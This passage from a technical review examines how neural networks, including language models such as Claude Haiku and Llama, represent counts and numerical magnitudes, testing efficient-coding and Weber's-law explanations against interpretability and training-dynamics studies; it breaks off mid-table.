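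Distances between vectors on this curve do not reliably reflect differences in count. As two counts move apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then becomes positive again. A count's vector can therefore be closer to that of a distant count than to that of a moderately distant one. Representational similarity analysis would miss much of the curve's order.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the bending as a way to fit many distinguishable counts into limited space. On a straight line, 150 counts need either very long vectors at the far end or very small steps. A curve can keep the vectors at similar lengths while leaving room between neighbours. It also lets the model compare the count with the line width. Some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A strong match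 then signals that the end of the line is near. (Theories of why networks learn such curves in the first place also draw on the statistics of language.)

The study also used a separate method to break the activations into features, directions that become active for a recognisable kind of input. Ten features respond to the character count, each over its own range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, much as neurons tuned to larger numbers have wider response curves.

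The researchers then changed the activations to test whether Haiku uses the curve. Removing the curve's main directions from one early layer made predictions much worse where a line break came next but hardly changed them elsewhere. As a comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. In a finer test, they took a line of 42 characters and replaced the average vector for that count with the average for another count. Changing only the six main directions, in three neighbouring layers, was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break.

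They also disrupted the count by changing the text. In records of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a place from which a line count may start. Inserting them in ordinary prose drew some attention heads away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the other 180 character pairs they tried had moderate effects. These experiments are good evidence that the model relies on the curve when it breaks lines, but they do not explain why the features' ranges widen.

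### Replications in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of the analysis on open-weight models. It wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and fitted linear probes to each layer. The best R² was 0.87 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 for Qwen3-8B and 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.36 for GPT-2. In the stronger models, three directions captured at least 94% of the variation between the average vectors, compared with the six that Gurnee and colleagues used for Haiku. Many features again responded most at a particular count.

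Size alone did not explain which models could do the task. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 20% of the line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%. T-Tech attributes the difference to training data. This suggests that some exposure to wrapped text matters, but it does not establish that the frequency of each count determines how precisely a model represents it.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) adds interventions on Llama-3.1-8B. For lines of 150 characters, removing the three main directions of the curve raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no such effect. Removing the directions found by the probes made little difference at widths up to 150, so the model does not necessarily rely on the directions from which a probe can recover the count.

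### Why the ranges widen

The widening ranges in Haiku resemble the infomax code for a population of neurons, in which common values have narrower response curves. Large counts are rarer than small ones because only long lines reach them. If each width in Gurnee and colleagues' test contributed the same amount of text, a count of 10 would occur between five and six times as often as a count of 100. But efficient coding depends on the frequencies in the training text, which includes code, emails and court rulings with their own line widths.

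Accumulated error could produce the same pattern. Haiku's early attention heads estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Each correction can be slightly off, and if these errors are independent, the typical total error grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If the estimate of average token length is consistently too high or too low for a given text, the error grows in proportion to the count, as in Weber's law. Features that respond to equal ranges of the estimated count would then respond to wider ranges of the true count as it grows, regardless of how often each count occurs in the input.

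Gurnee and colleagues suggest a related reason, that the start of the line provides a fixed reference point. Todd and colleagues lean towards frequency as the explanation. They found larger errors on wider lines, as they argue one would expect if the representation is most distorted for rarely seen values. But wider lines also contain more tokens to add up, so the pattern fits either explanation.

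The steps between neighbouring counts provide some evidence. Under infomax with inputs proportional to 1/s, the steps should shrink as the count grows, so that the curve covers the same distance between counts of 1 and 12 as between 12 and 150. T-Tech measured the angle of the average vectors in the plane of their two main directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the angle grew by about 1.9 degrees per character, and a straight line explained 98% of its variation. This looks much more like even spacing than logarithmic spacing. If the average vectors are evenly spaced, wider ranges would have to come from variation around the averages, which favours accumulated error.

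The angle is not a full measure of sensitivity, because it ignores every other direction and any change in distance from the centre. The analysis may also have helped to create the circle. Principal components of a smooth series often look like waves that span the whole series, and the curve completes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character lines in the test. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300 characters, the curve did not make a second turn, and the share of variation explained by an ideal helix fell from 0.69 to 0.18. Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues found the widening, may also space its counts differently from Llama.

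A more direct test would compare lines with the same character count but different numbers of tokens, such as 60 characters made up of ten long tokens or twenty short ones. If independent errors accumulate from token to token, the estimate should be less precise for the line with twenty tokens. If precision depends only on how often a count of 60 appeared in training, the estimates for the two lines should be equally precise.

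## How gradient descent makes networks more sensitive to common inputs

Efficient coding needs some limit on precision, and many artificial networks have no obvious one. Their activations have no noise at test time, and their layers often contain more units than the input has pixels. Benjamin and colleagues argue that training itself can take the place of a capacity limit. Under gradient descent, a network learns common features of the inputs before rare ones. If training stops before the rare features catch up, the network stays more sensitive to the common ones, even if it has the capacity to represent everything equally well.

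### A single layer that copies its input

The simplest example is a single layer that learns to reproduce its input. The layer computes x̂ = Wx, where x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and W is a matrix of weights. One choice of W passes every number through unchanged, so if the layer reproduces some inputs better than others, the difference must come from learning.

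Principal components divide the inputs into uncorrelated directions, and the variance λ of each component measures how much the inputs vary along it. Let w be the proportion of a component that the layer reproduces, starting at 0. The component adds λ(1 − w)² to the average squared error. Gradient descent changes w in proportion to the slope of this error, so in suitable units of time

dw/dt = λ(1 − w)
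w = 1 − exp(−λt)

Components with more variance cause larger errors, which gradient descent corrects faster. (Benjamin and colleagues call λ a standard deviation, but their derivation requires it to be the variance.) If one component has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 0.01, their weights w at t = 5 are 0.99 and 0.05. By t = 500 both exceed 0.99. The output's sensitivity to a component is w², so at t = 5 it is about 400 times higher for the first component than for the second. By t = 500 the two sensitivities are almost equal.

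*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that the comparison with a constraint is exact for linear networks of this kind. Stopping at time t gives the same weights as training to the end with an added penalty on each component. The penalty is the component's squared weight multiplied by λ/(exp(λt) − 1), where λ is the component's variance. At t = 5, this factor is about 29 times larger for the component with variance 0.01 than for the one with variance 1. Both factors shrink towards zero as training continues.

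Early in training, w is close to λt, so sensitivity is proportional to λ². If variance is proportional to frequency, this matches the infomax rule that J(s) is proportional to p(s)². As training continues, the exponent q in J(s) ∝ p(s)^q falls for each component from 2 to about 1.2 when λt reaches 1, and then approaches 0. The value of q measured in a trained network may therefore depend on how long the network trained.

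Training time also constrains a network differently from the capacity limit in the classical theory. That limit fixes the total of √J, so more precision for one value means less for another. In the linear network, each component learns at its own speed and the total keeps growing, so making one feature more common speeds up the learning of that feature without slowing the others. Larger networks may bring back some competition because, as Benjamin and colleagues note, a network may learn a feature more slowly once other features are good enough for the task.

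### Deeper networks and other tasks

Adding layers changes the shape of the learning curve. For N weight matrices in a row, with nothing nonlinear between them, the combined weight w follows

dw/dt = N·λ·w^(2 − 2/N)·(1 − w)

The speed at which w changes now depends on w itself, because improving one layer has little effect until the others pass some signal through. From a small starting value, w follows an S-shaped curve, barely moving at first, then rising steeply and leveling off. The table compares a single layer with a network that has one hidden layer (N = 2) and a starting weight of 0.001.

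| Training time t | Single layer, λ = 1 | Single layer, λ = 0.01 | One hidden layer, λ = 1 | One hidden layer, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

At t = 5, the deeper network has almost finished learning the first component but has barely started on the second. Depth makes the temporary gap between common and rare features much wider.

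The S-shaped solution comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They found that the time needed to learn a component is roughly inversely proportional to its strength, meaning how closely an input direction varies with the desired output. They assumed inputs with equal variance in every direction, so differences in input variance did not affect their result. Input variance does affect learning time when the desired output is the input itself, because a component's strength is then its variance.

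Benjamin and colleagues extend the argument to supervised learning, in which the network learns to produce a separate target such as a category label. If c is the covariance between a component and the target, a single layer follows

dw/dt = c − λw
w = (c/λ)·(1 − exp(−λt))

The network never learns a component with no relation to the target (c = 0), however common it is. If two components have the same final weight c/λ, the one with more variance reaches it first. But Benjamin and colleagues emphasise the case of two features equally correlated with the target, which is less favourable to their claim. With variances of 1 and 0.01, the high-variance feature has about twice the weight of the other at t = 5. The low-variance feature overtakes it at about t = 10.5 and ends with ten times the weight, because it needs a larger weight to have the same influence. Supervised learning can therefore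 favour common features early in training and rare ones later.

### Orientation and hue in image networks

Real image networks are nonlinear, so Benjamin and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly in three networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. Two of them, VGG16 and ResNet18, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The third is a vision transformer, which relates patches of the image to one another and uses almost no convolution.

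The researchers showed each network patches of parallel stripes with soft edges, rotated the stripes slightly, and measured each layer's sensitivity as the squared size of the change in its activations. In all three networks, sensitivity was highest near horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in photographs. The pattern was stronger in deeper layers. Untrained networks with random weights did not show it, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled a trained network's weights within each layer.

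They then retrained some of the networks on images rotated by 45 degrees, which made diagonal edges the most common. They did not retrain the transformer because it would have taken too much compute. The retrained networks became less sensitive to horizontal and vertical stripes and more sensitive to diagonal ones, but part of the old pattern remained. Benjamin and colleagues found that one possible architectural cause is pooling, a step in many networks that summarises the activations in small regions of the image. If these regions overlap on a square grid, as in the older network AlexNet, pooling itself raises sensitivity to horizontal and vertical orientations.

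Hue avoids this problem because a square grid of pixels does not favour any colour. Benjamin and colleagues showed ResNet18 images of a single uniform colour and varied the hue, or position on the colour wheel. Sensitivity followed the frequency of hues among strongly coloured pixels in ImageNet. When they trained the network again with every hue shifted by 90 degrees, its sensitivity shifted to match. This is their clearest evidence that the input distribution causes the pattern, because the architecture, the task and the shapes in the photographs all stayed the same. However, they show only one network for each condition and do not estimate the exponent that relates sensitivity to frequency.

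### Separating frequency from usefulness

Common features may also be more useful for the task, and a network might become sensitive to them for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, Benjamin and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network to sort striped images into 60 orientation bins. They controlled how informative each orientation was by deleting some of its labels at random.

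The network became most sensitive to the orientations with the most informative labels when all orientations were equally common, and to the common orientations when the labels were intact and the frequencies differed. The researchers then made the most common orientation three times as frequent as the rarest and deleted enough labels that every orientation supplied the same total number of bits of information. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations.

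The experiment separates frequency from label information, but common orientations still had more weight in the task because they had more labelled examples and training reduces the error summed over examples. If the rarest orientation kept all its labels, balancing the information would mean deleting only about 17% of the labels for the most common one, leaving it with about 2.5 times as many labelled examples as the rarest. The result supports the claim that gradient descent responds to frequency beyond what information alone would justify. It does not rule out that the network was simply improving where this reduced the total error most.

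### Twelve networks trained on rotated images

Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, ran a larger test with rotated images. They trained twelve VGG-16 networks from scratch, four on upright ImageNet photographs, four on photographs rotated by 22.5 degrees and four on photographs rotated by 45 degrees. A round, soft-edged mask kept the photographs' borders from adding horizontal and vertical lines. They also confirmed that the most common orientations in the training images had rotated with the photographs.

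Fisher information was estimated using natural images filtered to contain mainly one orientation, 48 for each orientation. The variation in a unit's responses to those 48 images was treated as noise. When the networks were trained on rotated photographs, the peaks in Fisher information in the middle and deep layers rotated too, and the bias was about as strong as after training on upright photographs. Untrained networks had a weak bias toward horizontal and vertical, which in the deepest layer was less than a fifth as strong as in a fully trained network.

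In the deep layers, precision was greatest about 5 degrees to either side of the most common orientation, with a dip in between. Infomax predicts that precision should be greatest exactly at that orientation, since it makes J(s) proportional to p(s)². Many units responded most strongly to exactly the common orientation, and a unit's response changes least around its own peak. Henderson and Serences suggest that such a code is better for detecting common orientations than for telling similar ones apart, which may be what recognising objects requires.

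They also examined a network at several points in training. The bias was already clear after 50,000 steps, and its overall size declined between steps 100,000 and 400,000, as would be expected if sensitivity to rare orientations was catching up. The peaks of the bias were as far as 15 degrees from the most common orientations at step 50,000, but moved closer with more training. The linear theory predicts the decline in the bias but not this movement of its peaks.

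### What remains after long training

If unlimited training removes the bias, a network trained for long enough should not have an efficient code. Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, raise this objection and add a constraint that remains however long the network trains. Their network compresses each 32-by-32-pixel image of stripes into five numbers, then reconstructs the image from them. After training mostly on stripes near horizontal and vertical, it was most precise for those orientations, and √J closely followed the training distribution.

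The five-number bottleneck is much closer to a classical capacity limit than to a limit on training time. The training procedure also pushes the five numbers towards an even spread over a fixed range. With only one number, an even spread would be enough to produce the percentile scale that infomax predicts. The experiment therefore more strongly supports the claim that a constrained network can learn an efficient code than the claim that limited training time can replace the constraint.

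Many networks are also trained with weight decay, a small penalty on large weights that limits them however long training continues. In a single linear layer, a penalty of size r stops each weight at λ/(λ + r), where λ is the variance of the corresponding input component. With r = 0.01, the weight for a component with a variance of 1 ends at 0.99, and the weight for one with a variance of 0.01 ends at 0.50. Benjamin and colleagues and Henderson and Serences both used weight decay, though with much smaller penalties. Benjamin and colleagues also mention randomness in training, such as the choice of examples at each step, as a possible cause. Their image experiments show that the input distribution matters but do not establish that incomplete learning is the reason.

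In nonlinear networks, a feature's frequency can affect how strongly they represent it, even when they have learned it perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output several yes-or-no features, some present in 50% of examples and others in 10%. Accuracy was perfect for all of them, but the rarer features explained less of the variance in the last hidden layer than common features of equal difficulty. Part of this difference arises because a feature present in 10% of examples has only 36% as much variance as one present in 50%, so it would explain less even if both changed the activations by the same amount.

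Difficulty can matter at least as much as frequency. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learned an easy feature and a hard one equally well. The easy feature explained over half the variance in the network's last hidden layer, and the hard one only about 5%. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed this gap but didn't close it, so learning order explains only part of it. A fair test of frequency's effect has to compare inputs that are equally hard to process.

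How far rare words lag behind common ones depends on the training method as well as on word frequencies. Language models usually train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the change to each weight. Sign descent is a simpler related method that changes every weight by the same amount at each step. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) compares sign descent with ordinary gradient descent in a linear model that predicts each word from the previous one. The kth most common word has a frequency proportional to k^−α. Sign descent scales better with vocabulary size than gradient descent if α is at most 1, and worse if α is larger.

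The theory of deeper networks also assumes very small starting weights. Benjamin and colleagues started their linear networks with weights 100 times smaller than usual, and *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which builds on the same theory to study nonlinear networks, reviews exact solutions that start from small random weights. In a different regime, which researchers call lazy, the hidden layers change little and training mainly adjusts the readout. The network still learns some patterns before others, but the order depends on how similar the network's representations of the inputs are, not directly on the inputs' variance.

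### From variance to magnitude

Variance and frequency are different quantities. A yes-or-no feature with frequency p has variance p(1 − p), which is close to p for rare features. But a feature present in 99% of inputs has the same low variance as one present in 1%. Benjamin and colleagues think this is reasonable, because a feature that is almost always present provides little information. For features that vary in strength, such as the contrast of an edge, a rare but strong feature can have more variance than a common but faint one.

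*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) reports that people identified features faster if they came from higher-variance channels of an image model. The correlation between reaction time and a channel's rank was 0.37, so most of the variation in speed had other causes. Because the model was built on efficient coding, the result is not evidence about whether gradient descent produces such a code.

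Orientation and hue are circular variables. They have no small or large values, so experiments on them cannot test Weber's law. The nearest thing to a magnitude in these studies is spatial frequency, the number of stripes in a given width. Benjamin and colleagues trained a linear network to reconstruct small patches of photographs, in which coarse patterns have more variance than fine ones. The threshold they calculated from the network's sensitivity was flat for coarse stripes and rose linearly beyond a certain fineness, much as human thresholds do. With more training, the network could resolve finer stripes, as children can with age. The researchers present such parallels as a proof of principle and do not claim that the brain performs gradient descent. The thresholds resemble Weber's law over part of the range, but the researchers did not vary how common coarse and fine patterns were.

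Whether the theory applies to a magnitude such as number depends on how the network's inputs encode it. If one input unit carries the value s, a linear network multiplies every value by the same weight, so it is equally sensitive at 5 and at 500, however often each occurs, and cannot compress the scale.

Suppose instead that each number has its own input unit, much as each token has its own vector in a language model, and that a single linear layer learns to reproduce which number it received. The learning formula then applies to each number separately, with its frequency in place of the variance:

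w(s) = 1 − exp(−p(s)·t)

Early in training, w(s) is nearly proportional to p(s). If p(s) is proportional to 1/s, the distance between the vectors for neighbouring numbers is nearly ten times smaller around 100 than around 10, as on a logarithmic scale. This compression moves to larger numbers as training continues. By the time w(100) reaches 0.63, the numbers from 1 to 10 all have weights above 0.99, so the distances between neighbouring numbers in that range are almost equal.

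Distances between numbers that are far apart don't follow a logarithmic scale at any stage of training, because every number's vector is at right angles to all the others. If the vector for 1 has length 1 early in training, the vector for 2 has length 0.5 and the vector for 1,000 has length 0.001. The distance from 1 to 2 is then 1.12, but from 1 to 1,000 it is only 1.00. Frequency can make the steps between small numbers larger, but the numbers can't form a number line until something else gives neighbouring numbers similar vectors.

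## Weber's law in vision networks without a skewed distribution of numbers

Under infomax, a network trained on images in which every number of objects is equally common should not follow Weber's law. Its discrimination threshold should be the same at 40 objects as at 10. Researchers can check this with artificial vision networks because they control how often each number occurs in the training images. The results so far suggest that number perception can depend on ratios without a skewed distribution of numbers, although the experiments are only loose tests of Weber's law itself.

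### Compressing images of squares

D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, trained variational autoencoders on 50,000 black-and-white images, each containing between 1 and 50 black squares. Every number was equally likely. The squares varied in size and never overlapped. Their total area was about the same for every number, so the networks could not use area as a substitute for number.

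A variational autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an image into a short list of values, 256 in this case, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the list. For each value the encoder produces a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. These networks therefore have internal noise, unlike the image classifiers in the previous section. Training minimises

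reconstruction error + penalty × |rate − C|

The rate measures how far the encoder's output for each image departs from one fixed bell-shaped distribution. If it never departed, the list would be the same noise for every image and carry no information. The penalty pushes the rate toward C, the capacity that the researchers choose.

D'Amato and colleagues set C at 14 levels from 50 to 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They estimated that an ideal code needs about 511 nats to describe the position and size of all the squares in a 50-square image, so at the lowest level the network must discard most of the detail. The highest level is more than the images need, even with a network's less efficient code.

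Nothing in this training refers to number. To measure thresholds, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier, a weighted sum of the 256 values, to judge whether an image contained more or fewer than 25 squares. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to its answers, assuming a logarithmic internal scale with constant noise, whose standard deviation is the Weber fraction. At a capacity of 5,000 nats, the Weber fraction was 0.11, so the classifier answered "more" about 84% of the time for 28 squares. At 50 nats it was 0.39, and the same accuracy required about 35 squares. Between these extremes, the Weber fraction fell as capacity increased, following a power function that levelled off above zero.

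The researchers also trained versions that had to estimate the number of squares as well as rebuild the image.

| Training | Capacity (nats) | Average error in estimated number | Weber fraction | Weber fraction with the smallest squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 5,000 | 1.71 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Reconstruction only | 50 | 5.08 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Reconstruction and number | 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
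| Reconstruction and number | 50 | 3.70 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Capacity and the training goal both affect precision. Training with number labels halved the Weber fraction at 5,000 nats. The network can encode every square exactly at that capacity, so the remaining errors probably come from how it arranges the information and how much of it a weighted sum can extract. When the network has little capacity, its estimates of number also depend on size, and its Weber fraction more than doubles when all the squares are very small.

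D'Amato and colleagues conclude that Weber's law requires neither a specific capacity limit nor a skewed distribution of numbers, such as the one Cheyette and Piantadosi assumed.

### How closely the thresholds follow Weber's law

A Weber fraction measured at a single reference number cannot show that the fraction is constant, and the fitted curve already assumes a logarithmic scale. D'Amato and colleagues report one other reference, 14, using images of 7 to 28 dots. The 5,000-nat network had a Weber fraction of 0.12 at this reference, so its threshold was about 1.7 dots, compared with 2.8 squares at a reference of 25.

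The Weber fraction would fall from 0.12 at 14 to 0.07 at 25 if the threshold were constant, as infomax predicts for equally common numbers, and to 0.09 if the threshold grew with the square root of the number. The measured fraction at 25 was 0.11, which is closer to the constant 0.12 that Weber's law predicts. But the two tests used different shapes, different ranges and separately trained classifiers, any of which could have changed the fraction by a few hundredths.

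The same network's errors in estimating number also grew almost linearly with the number of squares, with a correlation of 0.98. Weber's law requires the errors to be proportional to the number, which is a stricter condition than linear growth.

A classifier trained directly on number shows a similar loss of precision. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to sort dot images into 16 numbers from 1 to 30. It correctly classified 95.6% of new images of the same kind, but only 64.2% when the dots varied 50% more in size. On these harder images, it remained accurate for 1, 2 and 4 dots, but its answers for 6 or more spread over a wider range as the number of dots increased. The training set had equally many images of each number, so frequency in training cannot explain this difference.

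### Number-tuned units in trained and untrained networks

Earlier researchers looked for single units that respond to number, like the neurons Nieder and Miller found in monkeys. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network to classify ImageNet photographs and then showed it 336 images of dots or other simple shapes. One type of image had dots of similar size, another kept total area and density constant, and a third mixed shapes within an outline of constant size. Of the 37,632 units in the network's last convolutional layer, 9.6% responded differently to different numbers, with no detectable effect of image type.

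Each of these units had a preferred number, and the response curves had nearly the same width on a logarithmic axis. As with the monkeys' neurons, a power function (here a square root or cube root) fitted about as well as a logarithm. Nasr and colleagues trained a small additional network to read these units, and it judged correctly 81% of the time whether two images had the same number of dots.

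This experiment cannot show whether a skewed distribution is necessary, because the number of objects in photographs probably has one. In *Numerosity discrimination in deep neural networks*, Testolin, Zou and McClelland (2020) used photographs with a box marked around each object, and found that the frequency of each number of objects fell as the number increased, with an exponent of about 2.8.

Untrained networks avoid this problem because they have no training inputs to adapt to. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet and still found units tuned to number. They published the full study in 2021, with Gwangsu Kim as first author. KAIST, their university, attributes the tuning to the statistical complexity of the network's layered wiring. Shuffled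 weights keep their trained values, but Zhang and Wu found the same kind of units in a network with entirely random weights. By Nasr and colleagues' test, 12.8% of its units were tuned to number, more than in the trained network.

Zhang and Wu took this as evidence that the test was flawed. Nasr and colleagues had used seven images for each combination of number and image type. The share of tuned units in a trained network fell to about 2% with 20 images and to zero with 80. Zhang and Wu concluded that a network trained on object recognition has no number sense.

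That conclusion goes too far, because a unit passes the test only if image type has no significant effect on its response, and a larger sample makes smaller effects significant. The falling share of units that pass shows that hardly any unit's response is completely independent of the size and spacing of the dots. Many units together could still represent number well.

A later experiment supports this distinction. In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama tested networks on 16,000 images of everyday objects. A network trained on number scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 across 16 numbers, although only 19 of its 37,632 units passed the test. A network trained only on object recognition had 147 such units but classified number poorly. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*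 also reports that number units arising from object recognition were not critical to what a network later learned from explicit number training.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, tested whole layers of networks. A classifier reading a layer of AlexNet picked the array with more dots 84.5% of the time when the weights were random and 85.4% after training on ImageNet. This small gain was not typical of other architectures. In a related test with black and white dots, accuracy ranged from 59% to 97% across architectures before training and exceeded 95% in all 12 trained networks. Number can therefore be easy to read from a network with random weights, but only in some architectures.

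Training made a larger difference when number conflicted with proportion. In one task, the classifier had to choose the array with the higher proportion of white dots. When that array contained fewer white dots than the other, the classifier was right 49.9% of the time (chance) with untrained AlexNet and 60.6% with trained AlexNet. In all 12 architectures, training widened the angle between the directions that encode number and those that encode proportion. It also reduced the overlap between responses to different combinations of the two.

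Cho and colleagues found the same separation after training without category labels and after training on structured synthetic images. After training with shuffled labels, the two quantities were less separate than in an untrained network. The networks' learning thus depended on the structure of the task and images, but the experiments did not vary how often each number occurred or test whether thresholds grow in proportion to number.

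### Ratio dependence from the images themselves

Large numbers of objects can be harder to tell apart for reasons unrelated to frequency, such as crowding. Ten objects form 45 pairs and 50 objects form 1,225, so overlaps and near-contacts become much more common. D'Amato and colleagues ruled out overlaps, but a network with little capacity may still blur neighbouring squares together. Their low-capacity networks did underestimate large numbers, but a readout fitted to noisy data would also do this because it pulls its estimates towards the middle of the range.

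Noise can also accumulate over objects, as it may over tokens in Haiku's character count. If the errors were independent for each object, thresholds would grow as the square root of the number, a near miss to Weber's law. Thresholds would grow in proportion to the number, as Weber's law states, if the objects shared an error, for example if every signal in an image were 10% too strong.

Variation in size and area is a likely source of shared errors. Brandes and colleagues cite evidence that filters which enhance edges can approximate number through their combined activity. Suppose a network relies on the total length of the edges in an image. For N equal squares with a total area A, that length is

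4√(A·N)

On a logarithmic scale, the contributions of area (A) and number (N) add. If A varies from image to image by the same factor at every N, it therefore acts as noise of constant size on that scale, and a network that cannot fully correct for area will follow Weber's law. In one of Testolin and colleagues' training sets, total area varied eightfold, independently of number. *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019) found that visual features other than number affected the judgements of both people and deep networks, so neither fully corrected for them.

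In the main test by D'Amato and colleagues, total area was nearly constant, which largely removes this source of noise. Edge length would then grow as √N, and with constant noise the threshold would grow only as √N too. Edge length alone therefore does not explain why the Weber fraction was so similar at 14 and 25.

### What efficient coding can still explain

A defender of efficient coding can reply that the image features that indicate number, such as the width of the squares, can be unevenly distributed even when all numbers are equally common. The largest squares in the images were about 100 pixels wide, so the total black area was roughly 10,000 pixels. The typical width is therefore 20 pixels with 25 squares and 14 with 50. About half of the images have typical widths between 14 and 20 pixels, and the other half are spread between 20 and 100.

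This alone does not let infomax explain Weber's law, because infomax gives the same result whatever the units. If width depended only on number, the best code for width would still give every number the same threshold. The reply works only if the features also vary for reasons other than number, or if the objective is something other than infomax.

Training penalises wrong pixels, which gives these networks another objective. Leaving out one square of five makes about 2,000 pixels wrong, while leaving out one of 50 makes about 200 wrong. The penalty depends on the proportion of squares the network misses, so it is a form of relative error. The limit on the rate also resembles the version of Varshney and Sun's theory with compressed storage, in which minimising relative error leads to Weber's law for every input distribution. The calculation is only a rough guide, since the network encodes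 the squares' positions and sizes rather than their number directly. If it is right, the experiment supports efficient coding in the broad sense that capacity sets the precision, but it counts against input frequency as the reason for Weber's law.

Such arguments do not apply to untrained networks, which have not optimised anything. If their thresholds also grow in proportion to number, the explanation must lie in their architecture, the test images or the readout.

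Researchers could separate these explanations by training otherwise identical networks on sets of images that differ only in how often each number occurs. They would then measure each network's thresholds at several reference numbers, using the same balanced test images for all networks and without assuming a logarithmic scale. The table gives the predicted Weber fraction at 16 objects relative to that at 8.

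| Frequency of N objects in training | Infomax | Errors shared across the image | Independent errors for each object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to N | One quarter | The same | 0.7 times |
| Equal for all N | Half | The same | 0.7 times |
| Proportional to 1/N | The same | The same | 0.7 times |
| Proportional to 1/N² | Double | The same | 0.7 times |

Testolin and colleagues have come close to this experiment. They trained small autoencoders on three sets of images and tested them all on the same balanced images, at references of 8 and 16. In one training set, all numbers were equally common. In the other two, larger numbers were rarer, with frequency falling with an exponent of 2 in one and about 2.8 in the other, as in the photographs. The networks became sensitive to number in all three cases, but the results depended on the training set. They concluded that the architecture may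 contribute to Weber-like coding. However, the training sets also differed in the shapes, sizes and positions of the objects, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of frequency.

Efficient coding predicts that frequency matters less when capacity is ample, so repeating the comparison at several capacities would test it further. Making every square the same size would test the explanation based on pixel errors. A missing square would then produce the same number of wrong pixels however many squares the image contains. On that explanation, the threshold should stop growing in proportion to number, even if small numbers are the most common in training.

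## How language models represent the size of numbers

Researchers can test infomax on language models because they can count how often each number appears in text and read the model's vector for that number. Numbers in web text have an input-frequency exponent α of about 0.77, for which infomax with constant noise predicts a compression exponent β of about 0.23. Most studies find that language models compress large numbers, but their findings differ on the form of the representation. Cacioli estimated β at about 0.01, which corresponds to an almost exactly logarithmic scale, although the method may have produced part of that result.

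### How often each number appears

In 1992 Stanislas Dehaene and Jacques Mehler reported that small numbers are far more common in language than large ones, and that round numbers are unusually common for their size. Cacioli counted 6,046,515 mentions of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. A power law fitted to these counts had an exponent of 0.773, so a number ten times as large is about one-sixth as common.

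Cacioli regards this as close enough to a 1/s distribution, because any α between 0.5 and 1.5 should give approximately logarithmic compression. That range is too wide. At α = 0.5, infomax gives a square-root scale, on which the distance from 100 to 1,000 is ten times that from 1 to 10, whereas the two distances are equal on a logarithmic scale.

A single exponent also leaves out detail. Under Benford's law, the first digit of a number is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. A 1/s distribution produces this pattern, and Cacioli found that first digits in the web text matched it to within one or two percentage points. But a smooth power law with α = 0.77 would make 1 the first digit only about 26% of the time, so the real distribution must depart from a smooth power law, probably in part because of round numbers. Since infomax depends on the actual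 frequency of each value, it predicts both overall compression and extra sensitivity around common round numbers.

### Number lines, digits and strings

*Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) measured the spacing of numbers in six models. The researchers gave each model a few equations with the same number on both sides, followed by a new number and an equals sign, and took the vector at that last sign. The numbers came in clusters around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The researchers projected the vectors onto the first principal component, the main direction of variation, and calculated how much the gap between clusters grew from one power of ten to the next.

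The ratio of each gap to the previous one is 1 on a logarithmic scale and 10 on a linear scale. AlQuabeh and colleagues call this ratio β, but the compression exponent is its base-10 logarithm. The infomax prediction for that exponent, β = 0.23, corresponds to a gap ratio of 1.7.

The control was the same analysis run on random strings of letters of the same lengths as the numbers. In the table, "order" is the rank correlation between an item's position along the main direction and its expected place in the sequence.

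| Model | Gap ratio, numbers | Order, numbers | Gap ratio, letters | Order, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
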